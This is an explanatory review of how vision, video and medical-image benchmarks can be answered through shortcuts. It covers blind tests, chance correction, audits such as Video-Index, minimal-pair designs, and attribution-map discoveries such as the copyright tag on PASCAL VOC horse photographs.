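Inventing an image is a reliability problem, but it does not by itself earn a model points on a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues therefore ran four models on six established benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Two of the benchmarks use video and three are medical. Without the visual input, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, with a range of 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks.

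The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark called ReXVQA, with every X-ray removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore score higher than radiologists on this benchmark without seeing any X-rays. The result doesn't show who is better at reading X-rays, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source.

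### Subtracting chance

The 70% to 80% figure overstates how well models do without the images, because it divides one raw accuracy by another without subtracting what random guessing would score. Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test with images and 45% without them. The raw ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. But random guessing would score 25%, so the model is 35 points above chance with images and 20 points above without them. It keeps 20 ÷ 35, or about 57%, of its above-chance performance.

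Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use this correction:

blind retention = (blind accuracy − chance) ÷ (accuracy with pictures − chance)

The correction can change the conclusion. For a small open model, the benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse had nearly equal raw ratios, 83% and 85%, but their corrected ratios were 27% and 66%.

Asadi and colleagues report enough detail to apply the correction to one of their benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM. It has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, so chance accuracy is 20%.

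| | Without pictures | With pictures | Raw ratio | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 66% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 78% | 49% | 31% |

These numbers are still worryingly high for a benchmark of medical image reading, but they vary much more between models than the headline average suggests. They also contradict the claim in *Mirage* that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro gained 40 points from the pictures here, more than the 38% it scored without them. The problem with raw ratios is worst for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes/no questions, where random guessing would score 50%, which is 71% of a normal score of 70%.

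Chance also affects audits of single items. MMStar is a set of 1,500 four-option questions that its makers filtered so that the picture would be essential. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models on it and found that on 20.2% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was exactly the same with and without the picture. When they shuffled the results without the picture among the questions, so that any match was a coincidence, they still got 17.0%. The excess over chance was about 3 points, mostly in mathematics and science. On over half of the original 20.2%, every model was wrong both with and without the picture, which is little evidence that the text gave the answer away.

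### Guesses and refusals

The wording of a blind test also affects the results. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without pictures in two ways. They first left the prompt unchanged, as if a picture were attached, and then told the model that the picture was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried when the model was told.

They suggest that a model that answers as if it had a picture draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when guessing. This is possible, but they did not examine the model's internals, and asking a model to guess might just make it less careful. There is stronger support for the practical lesson that benchmark makers who use a "take your best guess" prompt to screen out guessable questions will probably miss some.

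Some models refuse to answer instead. In the MMStar audit, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano gave no readable choice on 10% of questions with pictures and 68% without them. Refusing is the right response to a missing picture, but it lowers the blind score without improving the benchmark. This could become a bigger problem as developers fix mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that cut the rate of mirages on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, but also caused some refusals when the image was fine. A model trained this way could score low on a blind test and still rely on the question's wording when it does get a picture.

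### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. To compare a set of models, an evaluator first runs them all without the pictures and removes every question that at least one of them answered correctly. The evaluator then compares the models on the remaining questions, with the pictures. The evaluator can also train a text-only model to find more questions to remove.

They applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and it removed 74% to 77% of the questions. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, 240 of 1,042 were left. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA and from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

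B-Clean removes many good questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean could remove nearly half of a benchmark whose wording contained no clues. Real models tend to make the same guesses, which would reduce this figure, but B-Clean has no step to distinguish a lucky guess from an answer based on a clue. Running each model several times with the options in a different order, and removing only the questions it keeps getting right, would remove fewer good questions.

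The remaining questions are also an unusual sample, because every model answered them wrongly without the image. They therefore include many whose wording suggests a wrong answer, and perhaps some whose answer key is wrong. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. It may have repeated some of its wrong blind answers even with the image, which would be evidence that it was using the wording. But the score is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.1 reads microscope images in general. Asadi and colleagues accept that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

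### Prior knowledge and patterns in the test

A blind score combines the two sources of success that Poliak and colleagues described. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls them knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts. A model uses a knowledge-based shortcut if it gives the height of a refrigerator from what it learned in its original training, and a statistical shortcut if it answers "2" to every counting question because "2" is usually right in that benchmark.

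A model can sometimes guess the answer without the image because some answers are much more common than others. In VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms filmed on video, 2 is the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions. CV-Bench asks which of two objects in a picture is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

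To measure such patterns, Brown and colleagues developed the Test-set Stress-Test:

1. Divide the benchmark's questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions and correct answers from four parts, without any pictures.
3. Score it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth, so that the model is never scored on a question it trained on.
5. Subtract the score that the same model got before any of this training.

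The model's prior knowledge contributes to both scores and largely cancels out, so the difference between them estimates what the model learned from the benchmark's own patterns. The text-only model was Qwen2-7B, a small open model. Its score on multiple-choice questions was the average probability it gave to the right option, and its score on numerical questions measured how close its answers were to the correct ones.

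| | Before training | After training | Change in points | GPT-4o without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

Results on VSI-Bench and MMMU were nearly opposite. On VSI-Bench, Qwen2-7B started with a low score and gained 17.9 points from the patterns. On MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, it gained nothing, although OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without pictures. GPT-4o probably relied on what it already knew. Another family of models' scores without pictures also suggest this, since they rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.

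Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both about what random guessing would give. Training raised these scores by 5.4 and 13.6 points, respectively. An ordinary blind test, which involves no training, could not have shown these gains.

The method has some weaknesses. The MMMU result depends on the scoring rule, because the share of questions Qwen2-7B got right did rise by 5.4 points. A stronger text-only model might also find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. The broad category "prior knowledge" could also include test questions that leaked into GPT-4o's training data. Asadi and colleagues found a hint of this kind of problem in a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, which did better without pictures when the prompt named the benchmark.

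Like any blind test, this one measures how well the questions can be answered without the image, not whether a given model answers them that way. The text-only model trains on the benchmark's correct answers, which a model under evaluation should never see. But a model can learn the same patterns from similar training data without seeing those answers. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent gain in spatial understanding didn't require the video.

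### Pruning VSI-Bench

A designer who knows which questions follow the patterns can remove them. Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each type of question. For example, they removed an object-size question if the object was close to the average size for its category. The filters cut 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, or 54%.

For the video model with extra training, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the normal score from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between them, the part of the score that needs the video, widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. To check whether having fewer questions explained the wider gap, the researchers ran ten trials, each time removing 54% of the questions at random. The gap stayed at 12.4 points on average, give or take 0.6.

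They also automated the process with a method called Iterative Bias Pruning, which removes the most predictable questions in batches and remeasures the rest after each batch, because pruning can create new patterns. Gururangan and colleagues noted in 2018 that if a designer deletes every false sentence containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence isn't false. At the same 54% removal rate, the automated version widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, better than random removal but worse than the handwritten filters. On MMMU, pruning did no better than random removal, as one would expect if there were few patterns to remove.

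The pruned benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, is better than the original but still imperfect. After extra training, the model still scored 32.0 blind, well above the 20.3 it got before that training. The gap between sighted and blind scores widened a lot for only two of the seven models tested, the two that had done best blind. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues had not yet run their stress test on the pruned version.

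### Changing the picture instead

None of this shows whether a model uses a picture when it receives one. A single answer can't show that, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines the model's internal activity. A simpler option is to do with pictures what Srikanth and Rudinger did with captions. The tester keeps the question the same, changes the picture so that the right answer changes, and checks whether the model's answer changes to match.

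Ye and colleagues built pairs of graphs that share a question but have different answers. A question might ask for the horizontal position of the lowest point, which is −1 in one graph and 6 in the other. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the graphs will give the same answer twice and score zero.

They used such pairs to study reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. After training on geometry problems with diagrams, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 23.8 points on a geometry benchmark. On pairs of graphs where it had to give the position of a named point, it gained 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero. An identical model that saw only grey rectangles during training still gained 12.5 points on the benchmark when tested with real diagrams. Almost all of these gains disappeared when the researchers removed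 the diagrams at test time. So the models did use the diagrams during the test, but a blind test alone would not have shown that about half of their improvement had nothing to do with learning to read diagrams.

### Visual ability in late 2026

Many of the models in these studies are now old, and a benchmark that can be passed without its images doesn't show that current models can't use images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what current models can do. Its benchmark has 544 short questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them, and 316 of the questions come with an image. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models tried each question six times.

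The five best models got 96% to 98% of all the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each variant, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16 and leaves little room for lucky guesses. Their estimate was 92% of families for GPT-6.2 Astra and an average of 86% for the top five.

The leading models differed most in the vision categories, such as counting objects and reading text in images. GPT-6.2 Astra met the 16-out-of-16 standard for 90% of families in these categories, Gemini 4 Carbon for 70% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 62%. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers were errors of perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second AI judge agreed with it 84% of the time.

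Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-out-of-16 score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the vision questions.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models misread everyday pictures, because the authors kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 got wrong. Most of the 18 models came out later, but they may have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. Some errors still came from relying on a question's wording. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the authors had changed.

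## Video questions answered without watching the video

Unlike a photograph, a video can show what changed, how fast it changed and what happened first. Anyone who treats a score on video questions as evidence that a model can follow these things assumes that the model needs many frames, in the right order, to answer.

By 2022 there was good reason to doubt that models had to watch the whole video to answer questions about it. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, built a model that answers from a single frame it picks from the video. It often did well compared with the large video models of the time, even on questions meant to cover several events. Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, trained models on single frames and matched the best results on several datasets. They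 concluded that those datasets mostly tested whether models could recognize still objects and scenes.

The largest audit so far is *Video-Index*, by Song, Xu and colleagues (2026). They counted 605 video benchmarks released over five years and tested 115 of them, all multiple-choice, in English and answerable without sound. They sampled up to 300 questions from most of the 115.

### Five levels of access

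Song and colleagues call each test an attack and the model or rule that runs it an attacker. They arrange the attacks in five levels, each giving attackers more information than the last. The levels are cumulative, so an attacker's score also counts at every later level.

At the option level, two attackers see only the possible answers. One always picks the most common answer position, and the other, Claude Opus 5, reads the options. On ExAct, which asks for the correct expert comment on a person's technique, Claude chose the right comment out of five for 240 of 300 questions. In one of them, the right comment was the only one that said "the participant" instead of "the player" and the only one that gave no reason for its advice.

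The text level adds the question, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each try to answer it without the video. One question in the benchmark MMR-V asks for a suitable title, and only one of its eleven options names a specific work, the television series *Black Mirror*. Both models chose that option, which was correct.

The pool level adds other questions from the evaluation and their answers. One attacker copies the answer to the most similar earlier question. This works on TimeScope, where a question about what a girl does after getting coffee appears twice with the same options and answer, once with a three-minute video and once with an hour-long one. Another attacker gives a small language model the eight most similar questions with their answers, and a third learns to predict the answer's letter from the question's wording. Like Brown and colleagues' stress test, this level measures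 which patterns are available to learn.

The frame level replaces the video with its middle frame or with captions. To make the captions, a separate model describes each of 32 frames in one short sentence, without seeing the question or the other frames. Claude Opus 5 then reads the 32 sentences in order and answers the question.

In the order-level test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, receive 32 video frames in random order. In a separate test, they receive frames from only a tenth of the video. With the frames shuffled, Gemini still correctly answered an MVBench question about what a person would do next.

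### When a benchmark breaks

Song and colleagues define a benchmark's exploitability at a given level as the best attacker's margin over random guessing:

exploitability = best attacker's accuracy − chance accuracy

They then compare this with the margin of a reference model that sees the video properly. The reference is Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames in order, or 128 frames for long videos on which 32 leave it close to chance. A benchmark breaks at the first level where:

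exploitability ≥ reference accuracy − chance accuracy − tolerance

The tolerance is 5 percentage points, roughly the margin of error for a score on 300 questions.

Suppose chance accuracy is 25%, the reference model scores 65% with the video, and the best blind reader scores 62%. Exploitability is 62 − 25, or 37 points. The threshold is 65 − 25 − 5, or 35 points, so the benchmark breaks at the text level if it has not already broken on the options. The reference model scores only 3 points above the best shortcut the researchers tried. A model that scored 85% would be 23 points above it, so a high enough score on a broken benchmark can still be informative.

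Chance accuracy appears on both sides of the rule and cancels out. In the example, the benchmark breaks because 62 is at least 65 − 5. This is a problem when the reference model does badly. If it scores 28% on a four-option test, an attacker that guesses at random will break the benchmark even if the wording contains no clues to the answer. The attacker's expected score is 25%, and it needs only 23%.

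This seems to have happened with LongTimeScope, a benchmark of very long videos that the audit lists as broken on its options alone. Random guessing scores 17%, and the reference model scored 16% with 32 frames and 19% with 128. Claude Opus 5 scored 45% with 600 frames, so the video helps a model that can process enough frames.

Another problem is that one attacker, Claude Opus 5, is a stronger model than the reference, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and might match it without the video partly because it is better at answering questions. Making Claude the reference raised the number of unbroken benchmarks from 38 to 48. Changing the tolerance has an even larger effect, with 45 benchmarks unbroken at 3 points and only 19 at 8 points. The order in which benchmarks break changes less. In each of these three checks, about four-fifths or more of the benchmark pairs that had broken at different levels kept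 their order.

### What the audit found

The middle column below gives the main results. For the right column, Song and colleagues counted only attacks relevant to what each benchmark claims to test.

| First level at which the benchmark breaks | All attacks | Relevant attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 17 | 17 |
| Question text | 13 | 6 |
| Other questions and answers | 5 | 6 |
| One frame or captions | 27 | 33 |
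| Shuffled or shortened video | 15 | 0 |
| Unbroken | 38 | 53 |

In the main audit, at least one attacker scored no more than the tolerance below the reference model on 35 benchmarks without seeing a frame. On most of the others, attackers needed some visual information to do so, and on 38 no attack succeeded.

Among the 78 benchmarks with complete results at the frame level, a single frame came within 5 points of the reference on 8, and captions did so on 23. One frame typically added only about 3 points to the best blind reader's score. The 27 breaks at this level therefore do not mean that a model can answer the questions in 27 benchmarks from one picture.

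Captions are also an unusual shortcut if the target capability is following events, because they span the whole video and Claude reads them in order. On Vinoground, where the videos in each pair differ in when events happen, a caption reader scored 76%, compared with 82% for the reference model and 50% for chance. Captions can evidently convey a sequence of events, so a question that can be answered from them doesn't require seeing the frames but may still require keeping track of time.

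Some video questions don't require a sequence of frames. If a benchmark asks what a person is holding, one frame may legitimately provide the answer, and shuffling the frames should do no harm. Similarly, a benchmark of scientific knowledge may reward facts that a model learned elsewhere. The recount in the right-hand column therefore applies the order attacks only to the 18 benchmarks that mainly test temporal abilities, and it leaves out the blind readers for the 32 that mainly test reasoning and knowledge. This raises the number of unbroken benchmarks to 53, but attackers that see no frames still break 29.

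Of the 18 temporal benchmarks, ten withstood every attack and six, including LongTimeScope, failed because of their answer options. Designers of such benchmarks need to check the answer options as well as the order of the frames.

Among benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% broke before any attacker saw a frame, compared with 19% of those released through 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from the text and pool levels, where the newer benchmarks account for 17 of the 18 breaks. Song and colleagues suggest that part of the increase comes from designers now using language models to write or polish questions. The resulting wording may give away the answer, or the options may contain recurring patterns.

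That explanation is plausible, but the trend is uncertain. The older group has only 26 benchmarks, of which five broke early. If three more had broken early, the group's share would have been 31%, closing most of the gap. A blind reader's median advantage over chance also did not rise steadily. It was 14 points for benchmarks released in 2023, 8 for 2024, 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026. Comparing human-written and model-written questions from the same year would test the explanation better.

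The audit's appendix lists three limitations. The audit covers only multiple-choice questions, not benchmarks that ask for a written answer. It also leaves out sound, including speech and subtitles, which can contain the answer or create another shortcut. The measured exploitability is a lower bound, because a stronger attacker might exploit a benchmark that the tested attackers could not.

A benchmark can also be less varied than its size suggests. In 63 of the benchmarks, at least half the questions had a near-duplicate. Song and colleagues estimated that a median of 32 distinct items would give the same variety as a sample of 200. Repetition matters even if no model exploits it, because a single weakness or lucky guess can affect many questions.

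### Shuffling the frames

On the 51 benchmarks with complete results at the order level, a model shown shuffled frames kept a median of 96% of its normal accuracy. With a tenth of the video, it kept 78%.

These are raw ratios, with the weakness that affected Asadi and colleagues' results for missing pictures. Subtracting chance makes little difference when accuracy barely falls. If a model scores 65% on a four-option benchmark and keeps 96% of that, it scores 62.4% and keeps 94% of its above-chance performance. It matters far more on benchmarks that do depend on order, as these figures from Song and colleagues show:

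| | Chance | No video | One frame | 32 frames in order | Raw share kept after shuffling | Share kept after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25% | 57% | 57% | 70% | 105% | 108% |
| MLVU | 25% | 57% | 57% | 65% | 98% | 97% |
| TOMATO | 20% | 19% | 22% | 43% | 66% | 37% |
| Vinoground | 50% | 50% | 54% | 82% | 66% | 13% |
| TVBench | 33% | 41% | 44% | 63% | 48% | none |

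The last column is approximate because the scores behind it may not cover exactly the same questions. Even so, TVBench's raw figure of 48% is a very misleading measure of how much performance remained, because 48% of 63% is a score of about 30%, which is below chance.

Video-MME tests general video understanding and MLVU tests understanding of long videos, while the other three focus on temporal order. Shuffling hardly affected accuracy on the first two but severely reduced it on the other three. The 96% median therefore describes video benchmarks in general, many of which are not specifically meant to test order. Fifteen of the audited benchmarks were described in their papers as tests of temporal reasoning. Six of these kept more than 90% of their accuracy after shuffling, which casts serious doubt on that description. But six of the seven that reached the order level lost at least a quarter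 of their accuracy.

A model that keeps its score after a video's frames are shuffled may be ignoring their order, or it may be working out the original order, which requires some understanding of how events unfold. If the frames show a whole egg, a cracked egg and an omelette, knowing about cooking is enough to sort them. Clocks and shadows can also help. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could ask the model to sort the frames and then check whether it still answers well when the frames are hard to sort.

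A fall in accuracy is ambiguous for a different reason: the model may do worse because shuffled video is unfamiliar, like the shuffled image patches in the tests of shape and texture. On TVBench and Vinoground, though, scores were also far below normal when models were given only one frame. Together, the two tests are fairly good evidence that the models were using information spread over time.

### Which frames matter

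Ok and Lee (2026), in *TEMPCORE*, keep the number of frames the same and change which ones a model sees. An image-text model called SigLIP first scores every frame by how well it matches the question and the correct answer. Eight small video models then answer each question twice, once with the 32 most relevant frames and once with the 32 least relevant. For each question:

frame sensitivity = (models right with relevant frames − models right with irrelevant frames) ÷ number of models

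If five of the eight models answer correctly with the relevant frames and two with the irrelevant ones, the question's sensitivity is 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. Ok and Lee count a question as sensitive if this value is above 0.15 or below −0.15, so a difference of one model isn't enough. They include negative values because a frame can match the words of a question and still mislead. They exclude any question that at least half the models answered correctly when they saw only grey images.

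By this standard, 5.5% of the questions in MVBench are sensitive to the choice of frames. The figure is 7.3% for NExTQA, 19.2% for EgoSchema, 19.5% for LongVideoBench, 25.6% for Video-MME and 31.0% for MLVU.

The low figures for short videos are partly a product of the method. Both selections start from one frame per second of video, to avoid choosing 32 nearly identical frames, so both cover the whole of a 20-second clip. A question that depends entirely on the order of events would then count as insensitive to frame choice, because a model could follow the order with either selection. A question also counts as insensitive if every model fails both times, though we learn little from that about what a better model would need. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and typically got about half the questions right, so more questions might turn out to be sensitive with stronger models.

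The measure can also pick out questions that don't require temporal reasoning. If an hour-long video shows a car for two seconds and the question asks for its colour, a model needs the right frames, but their order doesn't matter. So Ok and Lee say that their subsets do not measure temporal reasoning. They call frame sensitivity a necessary condition for it, but the short clips suggest that even this is too strong. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the method can miss questions about causal order or duration.

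*VideoKR* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer questions from three benchmarks that require specialist knowledge after seeing only a single video frame. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and a large Qwen model each received the question, the options and one frame chosen at random. A question counted as solvable from one frame only if the model answered it correctly in all three trials.

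The models solved 35% to 39% of VideoMMMU this way, 41% to 50% of MMVU and 13% to 23% of SciVideoBench. The three-trial rule screens out most lucky guesses, but not correct answers from a model that favours the same option every time. It also cannot show that the frame supplied the answer. In the audit by Song and colleagues, accuracy on VideoMMMU was 56% without video and 59% with one frame, so the models probably relied mostly on the text for that benchmark.

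In another respect, the test is too lenient on the benchmarks. A random frame may miss the one moment that shows the answer, so a model's failure with that frame does not prove that the question needs continuous video. The 2022 model of Buch and colleagues, by contrast, could choose its frame.

Fu and colleagues used the results to build a new benchmark, VideoKR-Eval. They kept the 1,254 questions that none of the three models could solve from one frame, and asked experts to write 746 new ones for videos whose questions at least one model had solved that way. The same models solved about 10% of the new benchmark from one frame. That is a clear improvement, but other models with different knowledge might solve more.

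### Minimal pairs

A benchmark designer can make shortcuts less useful by writing minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical items with different right answers. Srikanth and Rudinger did this with captions, and Ye and colleagues did it with graphs. For video, the two clips should contain the same objects and scenery and differ only in what happens over time. For example, a door might open in one clip and close in the other, with the same question for both.

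*TimeBlind* (2026) follows this approach. After the videos are paired with questions, people check that the static content is identical, that the videos differ only in the temporal detail under test, and that the questions and answers are clear and correct. The first check makes a single frame much less useful for answering, and using the same question for both videos stops its wording from favouring either answer.

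The results in the *Video-Index* audit suggest that minimal pairs work. Accuracy on TimeBlind was 47% without video, 49% with one frame and 71% with 32 frames in order. Shuffling the frames cut accuracy to roughly 43%. Attackers that had seen other questions and their answers scored at least 21 points below chance, probably because the most similar question was often the other half of the pair, which had the opposite answer. An attacker that learned to reverse that answer could do well, so even minimal pairs are vulnerable if their answers leak.

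*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), which Krojer and colleagues released in 2025, gives credit only if a model answers both halves of a pair correctly. As with Ye and colleagues' graphs, a model that repeats the same answer gets no credit. A model that guesses between two options gets both halves right a quarter of the time.

MVP has 55,000 questions about physical events, including ones on first-person footage, robots handling objects, and intuitive physics tests from cognitive science. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best model then available scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing. Because the result is from 2025, it is weak evidence about current models.

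The *Video-Index* audit scored TimeBlind's questions one at a time, so its accuracy figures are not comparable with pair scores, which count a pair only when both answers are right. If a model gets 71% of single questions right across complete pairs, its pair score could be anywhere from 42%, if every error falls in a different pair, to 71%, if errors always come two to a pair.

A weakness of minimal pairs is that the clips may differ in a way the designer did not notice. Playing a clip backwards to create the second one, for example, reverses the order of events but also makes smoke sink and water flow uphill. A model could learn to spot reversed footage without following what happens in it. Human reviewers can catch obvious differences, but one-frame and shuffled-frame tests are still useful for finding others.

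### Keeping only the hardest questions

Song and colleagues also used their attacks to choose questions for a new benchmark, which shares the paper's name, Video-Index. They started with 505,518 questions and removed any that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text, the options or one frame. They also removed any that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B could answer from 32 frames, shuffled or in order. After Claude Opus 5 had checked the answers against the frames, they chose 840 of the questions that best resisted the attacks.

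Removing questions that a small model can answer from frames in the right order does not target shortcuts, because the model may be answering from what the video shows. The filter therefore selects for difficulty as well as resistance to shortcuts, and it favours questions that these particular models get wrong.

| | With video | Text only | Temporal questions, with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3% | 18.7% | 83.7% |
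| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5% | 20.7% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8% | 21.3% | 56.2% |
| People | 55.0% | 17.5% | 68.0% |
| Molmo2-8B, fixed frames | 19.0% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fixed frames | 9.5% | 1.4% | 11.4% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.4% without video, far below random guessing, because the researchers had already removed the questions that it answered correctly from text. The other small models also scored badly without video, between 2% and 8%, probably because they tend to make the same mistakes. The gap of more than 37 points between Claude Opus 5 and the best open model, Molmo2-8B, is therefore likely exaggerated. Claude may also have benefited from checking the answers, if it was more likely to approve questions that it understood.

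These problems don't explain the agents' large gains from video. GPT-6 Astra scored about 61 points higher with the video than without it, and it beat the human volunteers on the temporal questions. The agents could extract frames, arrange them in grids and zoom in on details, which models can't do with fixed input. Claude Opus 5 scored about 20 points higher with these tools than with fixed input on the same questions.

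One of the 840 questions asks which transformation is taking place in a reversed clip of a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis. All nine open models that Song and colleagues tested, and Claude Opus 5 with fixed frames, answered that the insect turns into a butterfly. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with tools correctly answered that the butterfly turns back into the insect.

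## X-ray and photo classifiers that read marks in the picture

Removing a cue and measuring the drop in accuracy works only if someone suspects the cue. Copyright tags on some of the horse photographs in a popular benchmark went unnoticed for almost a decade, until researchers calculated which pixels had contributed to a classifier's answers. Researchers can also study the activity of a model's internal units. Both methods can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to test for, but their results are easy to misread.

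### A copyright tag on the horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that uses statistics of small patches from different regions of a picture. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. On horses, the network scored 82% and the older method 80%. This looks odd in hindsight, because the older method did much worse on every other animal. On dogs it scored 42%, against 76% for the network.

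Lapuschkin and colleagues made attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to an answer. For a horse photograph, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one.

When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. It used the tag in those pictures, but edits to single pictures don't measure its accuracy on horses without tags. Since four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, much of its score must have come from other cues. Many of those photographs came from riding competitions,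 and the maps often highlighted the hurdles.

### From one map to many

The maps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the classifier's score for a category among the pixels. For a neural network it works like this:

1. Run the picture through the network and note the score for the category, say 6 for "horse".
2. Divide the 6 among the units that feed into the output, in proportion to their contributions. If two units contributed in the ratio 2 to 1, they get 4 and 2.
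3. Divide each unit's credit in the same way among the units in the layer before it, and add up what each of those receives.
4. Repeat until the credit reaches the pixels.

In symbols:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij ÷ Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

R is a unit's credit, and z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer. The pixels' credits add up to the original score. Gradient maps, which are also common, show how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers can't be certain from either method what would happen if they removed a whole object or tag, so they still need to edit the picture and run the model again.

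Looking through thousands of maps is slow, and a person may dismiss one strange map as a fluke. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore shrank the maps for a category to a common size and used an algorithm to group similar ones. The algorithm indicates how many clearly separate groups there are, so a person only has to inspect a few. The horse maps fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in tall photographs, and tags in wide photographs. The tags probably formed two groups because resizing put them in different places, which suggests that the method would work less well for a mark whose position varies from picture to picture.

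Clustering also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needs square pictures, so the researchers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes the filling was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. People who had inspected maps from all 20 categories had missed this. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output.

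### COVID-19 detectors at another hospital

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the film, then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones from a single American institution. Their networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first collection.

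Such a drop could also occur because the disease is harder to see in the new X-rays. X-rays in publications probably show more obvious disease, whereas the Spanish dataset took its labels from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs might look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and simpler models did no better.

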